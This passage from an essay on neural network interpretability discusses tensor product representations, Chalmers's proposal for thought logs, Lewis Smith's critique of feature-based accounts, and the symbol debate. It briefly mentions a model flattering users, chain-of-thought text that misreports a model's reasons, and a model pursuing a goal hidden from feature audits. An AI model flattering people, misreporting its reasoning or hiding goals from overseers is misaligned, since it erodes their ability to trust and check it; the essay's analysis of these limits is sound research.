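On this view a network can have some of these properties without the others. The experiments with withheld role–filler pairs test most directly whether roles and fillers are independent, and provide much less evidence about logical operators. GPT-OSS answers most syllogisms correctly, but neither this behaviour nor a role–filler code for the words "no" and "some" explains how the model reasons with those words.

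### Beliefs, goals and the content of a vector

David Chalmers gives a different argument for comparing vectors to sentences in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that researchers should explain AI systems partly through propositional attitudes, as we explain people. A proposition is what a statement expresses, for example that it is hot outside. An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or giving it a probability of 0.5.

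A list of active concepts leaves out how the concepts combine and what role the resulting proposition plays in the system. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a complete proposition, such as "an earthquake has occurred", could be part of the system's picture of the world or one of its goals.

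Chalmers proposes that researchers work towards a thought log, a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then the judgement (with probability 0.8) that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. Ideally, it would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it.

Existing methods fall short of this in different ways. In 2022, Meng and colleagues located activations in GPT-J that matter for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Editing the model at such a point can make it complete the sentence with "Rome" instead. The edited model also outputs advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, so the change affects more than one sentence. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" doesn't produce "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers takes this as a sign that the method hasn't found a robust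 representation of the proposition.

Probes need examples that the researcher already knows to be true or false, which are easy to get for a board game but hard to get for most real-world subjects. Propositional probes can combine separately decoded names and countries into statements, but only for relations chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need a list of propositions, though some of their features may describe what the model does rather than what it represents. For example, a sycophancy feature may be active when a model flatters someone, even if the model has no concept of flattery.

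Chalmers also doubts that these methods extend easily to goals and probabilities. A model's written chain of thought already consists of sentences and can state both, but it may misreport the model's reasons and omit important steps.

These methods rest on two philosophical ideas about what gives an internal state its content. The first is that a state represents cats if it carries information about cats, which is what probes test. The second is that it represents cats if the system uses it to guide behaviour towards cats, which is what interventions test. Chalmers reports that philosophers increasingly combine the two, because the first works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the second often leaves a state's content indeterminate.

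He holds that a network can have propositional attitudes without a language of thought, so his programme doesn't require vectors to resemble sentences. He is willing to say that even a thermostat has a goal in a broad sense. A proposition can describe what a vector represents, as a caption describes what a photograph shows. A thought log could therefore be accurate whether the model used a TPR, tags on separate tokens or a code nobody has yet proposed.

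### Labels and degrees

An English label may fit a direction only partly. Chalmers notes that other bridges can also activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Features with similar labels can also have different effects, as the test on the colour of grass showed.

Lewis Smith, who was on Google DeepMind's interpretability team when he wrote his critique of the feature account, found a similar mismatch in small Pythia models. In sentences with relative clauses, several SAE features seemed to record whether a noun was singular or plural. But judging by the texts that activated them most strongly, these features seemed to have narrower meanings. Smith argues that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it, which may vary between contexts. Some variables may also not stand for anything in the text. For example, a program that repeats a step five times needs a counter,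 but the counter needn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output.

Another difference is that words are discrete, while vectors can vary continuously. McCoy and colleagues point out that a TPR can bind a role to a weighted blend of fillers, or a filler to a blend of roles. For "the hunter saw the wolf with the telescope", a network that leaned towards the hunter having the telescope might use

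telescope ⊗ (0.8 × hunter's instrument + 0.2 × wolf's possession)

Smolensky and others have developed codes of this kind, called Gradient Symbol Systems, for aspects of cognition that are partly discrete and partly continuous. The experiments on language models used only whole fillers and whole roles, so they don't show whether the models use such blends.

Blending can also lose information that a list of sentences would keep. Suppose a network is undecided between "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", and averages their codes from the earlier example:

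½ × [[1, 1], [1, −1]] + ½ × [[1, −1], [1, 1]] = [[1, 0], [1, 0]]

Averaging "cats chase cats" and "dogs chase dogs" gives

½ × [[2, 0], [0, 0]] + ½ × [[0, 0], [2, 0]] = [[1, 0], [1, 0]]

The blends are identical. Each records that either animal could be the chaser and either could be the one chased, but not whether the two are the same kind of animal. Two separate sentences, each with a probability of ½, would preserve this information.

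### Knowledge that no vector states

Smith's main objection is that a network can have knowledge that it doesn't represent explicitly anywhere. He distinguishes two forms of the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak form, networks represent some things as directions, and in the strong form, they represent everything this way. If the strong form were true and each direction had a single meaning that people could understand, a long enough list of features would completely describe the model. Smith accepts the weak form, but he doubts the strong form and the assumption that each direction has a single understandable meaning.

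He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess program could store the rule for how knights move and look it up, but something then has to apply the rule. If applying a rule always required another stored rule, the program would never make a move. At some point its parts must simply work in a way that produces legal moves, and in this sense the program represents the rule only tacitly.

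Smith also gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that compares moves partly by searching through possible continuations. If it chooses one move over another because a long search gave the first a higher value, the reason may be spread across the whole search, with no single internal variable containing it.

Some relations in language models may be tacit in a similar way. If a model tags Alice and France with matching binding IDs, neither vector has to encode that Alice lives in France, because the model can use the match when a question requires it. Likewise, the matrix in a linear relational embedding summarises what many layers do to a subject's vector, and the model needn't store that matrix anywhere.

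A defender of the feature account can reply that tacit processes still take explicit inputs and produce explicit results. Features might then describe most of what researchers want to know, even if they don't describe how each step works. Smith agrees that SAEs are useful for exploring a model, but he worries about plans to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking them for dangerous goals. Many animals behave as if they were trying to have as many descendants as possible, though nothing inside them represents that goal. A model could likewise pursue a goal that wouldn't appear in a list of its features.

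The strong form is hard to test because researchers don't agree on what counts as a feature. Smith suggested that a structure that has a clear function but doesn't fit the feature model would be evidence against the strong form. He gave circular features as an example, but defenders can broaden the definition to include them, as Engels and colleagues did. If the definition keeps expanding to fit each new finding, the hypothesis becomes harder to refute and predicts less.

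### Maps

Formats other than sentences, such as maps, can also encode relations. A map of ten towns needs 20 coordinates, and from these a reader can work out which of any two towns is further north. Stating this for every pair would take 45 sentences. The map also makes some inferences automatic. If York is above Leeds and Leeds is above Sheffield, York must be above Sheffield.

Chalmers says the content of map-like representations, such as a mouse's representation of places, can be true or false. He suggests describing this content as a spatial structure or a set of possible situations instead of a sentence-like proposition.

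Some structures in networks resemble maps. Days of the week lie on a circle, and distances between word vectors approximate distances in a parse tree. Each position is a property of a single item, which fits the feature account. The relation between two items comes from comparing their positions, so the network doesn't need a separate feature for *two days after* or a role–filler pair for each pair of days.

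Maps suit only some relations, however. Suppose a network gave each animal a single number and treated an animal as chasing every animal with a lower one. If dogs chase cats and cats chase mice, dogs would have to chase mice. Real chases don't follow this rule, and neither does helping. It is also hard to leave details unspecified on a map. The sentence "York is north of Leeds" doesn't specify a distance, but a map that shows the towns as points has to put some distance between them. A code that resembles a sentence still seems a better fit for "the captain helped the baker".

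### Are networks approximately symbolic?

McCoy and colleagues use their experiments to revisit the old debate about neural networks and symbols. Eliminativists hold that the success of neural networks allows us to drop symbols from theories of the mind, except perhaps as a rough summary. Implementationalists hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, an intermediate position that Smolensky proposed in 1988. It holds that neural networks approach symbol systems in some limit but in practice realise them only approximately.

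They give two pieces of evidence. About one in ten of their edits to GPT-OSS failed, whereas a true symbol system would have responded correctly every time. Also, the decoder for GPT-OSS's full stops scored 0.71 on real vectors but 0.96 on copies calculated from a fitted TPR. They take this to mean that the real vectors only approximate the symbolic structure that the copies have exactly.

But the copies have an advantage whether or not the model's code approaches a symbol system, because the researchers calculate each copy from the correct list of words and positions, using a formula fitted to 200,000 sentences. Suppose the signal for "polite" as the second word has a strength of 0.9 in one sentence, 0.8 in another and 0.4 in a third, and the decoder reports the word only when the strength is above 0.5. It would miss the word in the third sentence. The copies would give the signal its average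 strength, 0.7, in all three sentences, so the decoder would get them all right.

The result would be the same whatever made the signal vary. The variation could be noise, as a simple version of limitivism would suggest. Or the model could record a word more weakly when it matters less for predicting what comes next. The contribution of "polite" could also depend on the noun it describes, in a way that a sum of separate pairs can't express. In the last two cases, the variation would be useful information for the model, even though it looks like noise when decoded. McCoy and colleagues think departures from exact symbols probably help networks combine systematic structure with fuzzier statistical knowledge.

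One way to test this is to see whether cleaner vectors help the language model itself. When GPT-OSS answered problems from copies of its own input vectors, its accuracy hardly changed, whereas the decoder had gained 25 points. GPT-OSS normally got about a quarter of the syllogisms wrong, so it had room to improve. This is some evidence against the idea that imprecise encoding limits the model's accuracy, but it isn't conclusive, because the mistakes on syllogisms may come from the reasoning and not from how the model encodes the premises.

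The failed edits are ambiguous too, because an edit can fail if the network is only approximately symbolic or if the researchers tested the wrong roles. The same problem arises with small transformers trained to sort letters, where the best role scheme gave an accuracy of only 87%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these networks might use a rough version of a TPR, or an exact one with roles that nobody has tried. In contrast, copies for recurrent networks that reverse lists were at least 99.98% accurate in all ten runs, so those networks are hard to distinguish from exact implementations.

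McCoy and colleagues don't commit to a particular limit. The ones they mention include unlimited training, unlimited network size, perfect numerical precision and the absence of noise. Each would lead to different predictions. If the limit is unlimited training, for example, the fit should improve between early and late checkpoints of the same model.

An eliminativist could also accept all of these measurements. Every task in the study is fully systematic, so a simple program could solve it perfectly, and a symbolic summary is most likely to work well on such tasks. Ordinary language would be a harder test, since meaning there depends partly on context and statistical regularities. McCoy and colleagues leave that test to future work.

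### Composed codes and new combinations

Many studies have found that even networks with composed representations have trouble with new combinations. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced the SCAN commands in 2018 partly to test networks on such combinations. In one experiment, they trained recurrent networks on "jump" only by itself, and on many longer commands with other verbs, such as "walk twice". The networks almost always failed on commands like "jump twice". Yet the SCAN network that Soulos and colleagues studied, which used a role–filler code, carried out nearly all new commands correctly, though its training had presumably included each of their words in many other commands.

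One explanation, suggested by McCoy and colleagues' word2vec example, is that training composes only the combinations a network encounters. This could happen with roles if a network stored a separate vector for every role–filler pair, all of them random at first. Training would gradually move the vectors for animals being chased into a regular pattern, in which each is *B* times the animal's ordinary vector. If hedgehogs were never chased in the training data, training would never change the vector for *hedgehogs as chased*, so it would stay random. A researcher who noticed the pattern could calculate what that vector should be by multiplying the ordinary vector for hedgehogs by *B*, but no part of the network does this multiplication.

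A transformer might have such a part, since an attention head applies the same matrix to every word it reads. The transformer could then produce the right vector for *hedgehogs as chased* the first time it read about hedgehogs being chased. But it could still fail if the head didn't find the object of the sentence, or if later layers had never learned to use that vector.

To tell these failures apart, researchers could leave some role–filler pairs out of a network's training, fit a TPR to the remaining pairs, and use it to calculate the missing vectors. If the network answered correctly when given a calculated vector but not when it produced its own, the problem would be in how it builds its representations. If it also failed with the calculated vector, the problem would probably be in how it uses them. McCoy and colleagues withheld pairs only from the fit, so their results can't distinguish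 these cases.

The failures support Fodor and McLaughlin's second objection, since a network can have a systematic code without being systematic in every case. In *Connectionism and Systematicity*, Phillips (1994) argued that feedforward and recurrent networks, as researchers then used them, could not show strong systematicity, roughly the ability to handle words in positions where they never appeared in training. He also argued that the difference between concatenative and functional compositionality wasn't the critical issue. A network can perfectly recover the parts of every familiar sentence from its code and still fail on a new combination.

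Large language models may rarely face this problem, because their training data probably contain most common nouns as both subjects and objects. But children learn from orders of magnitude less language, according to McCoy and colleagues. If a network becomes systematic only by training on most combinations of nouns and roles, it doesn't explain how people become systematic after hearing so few.
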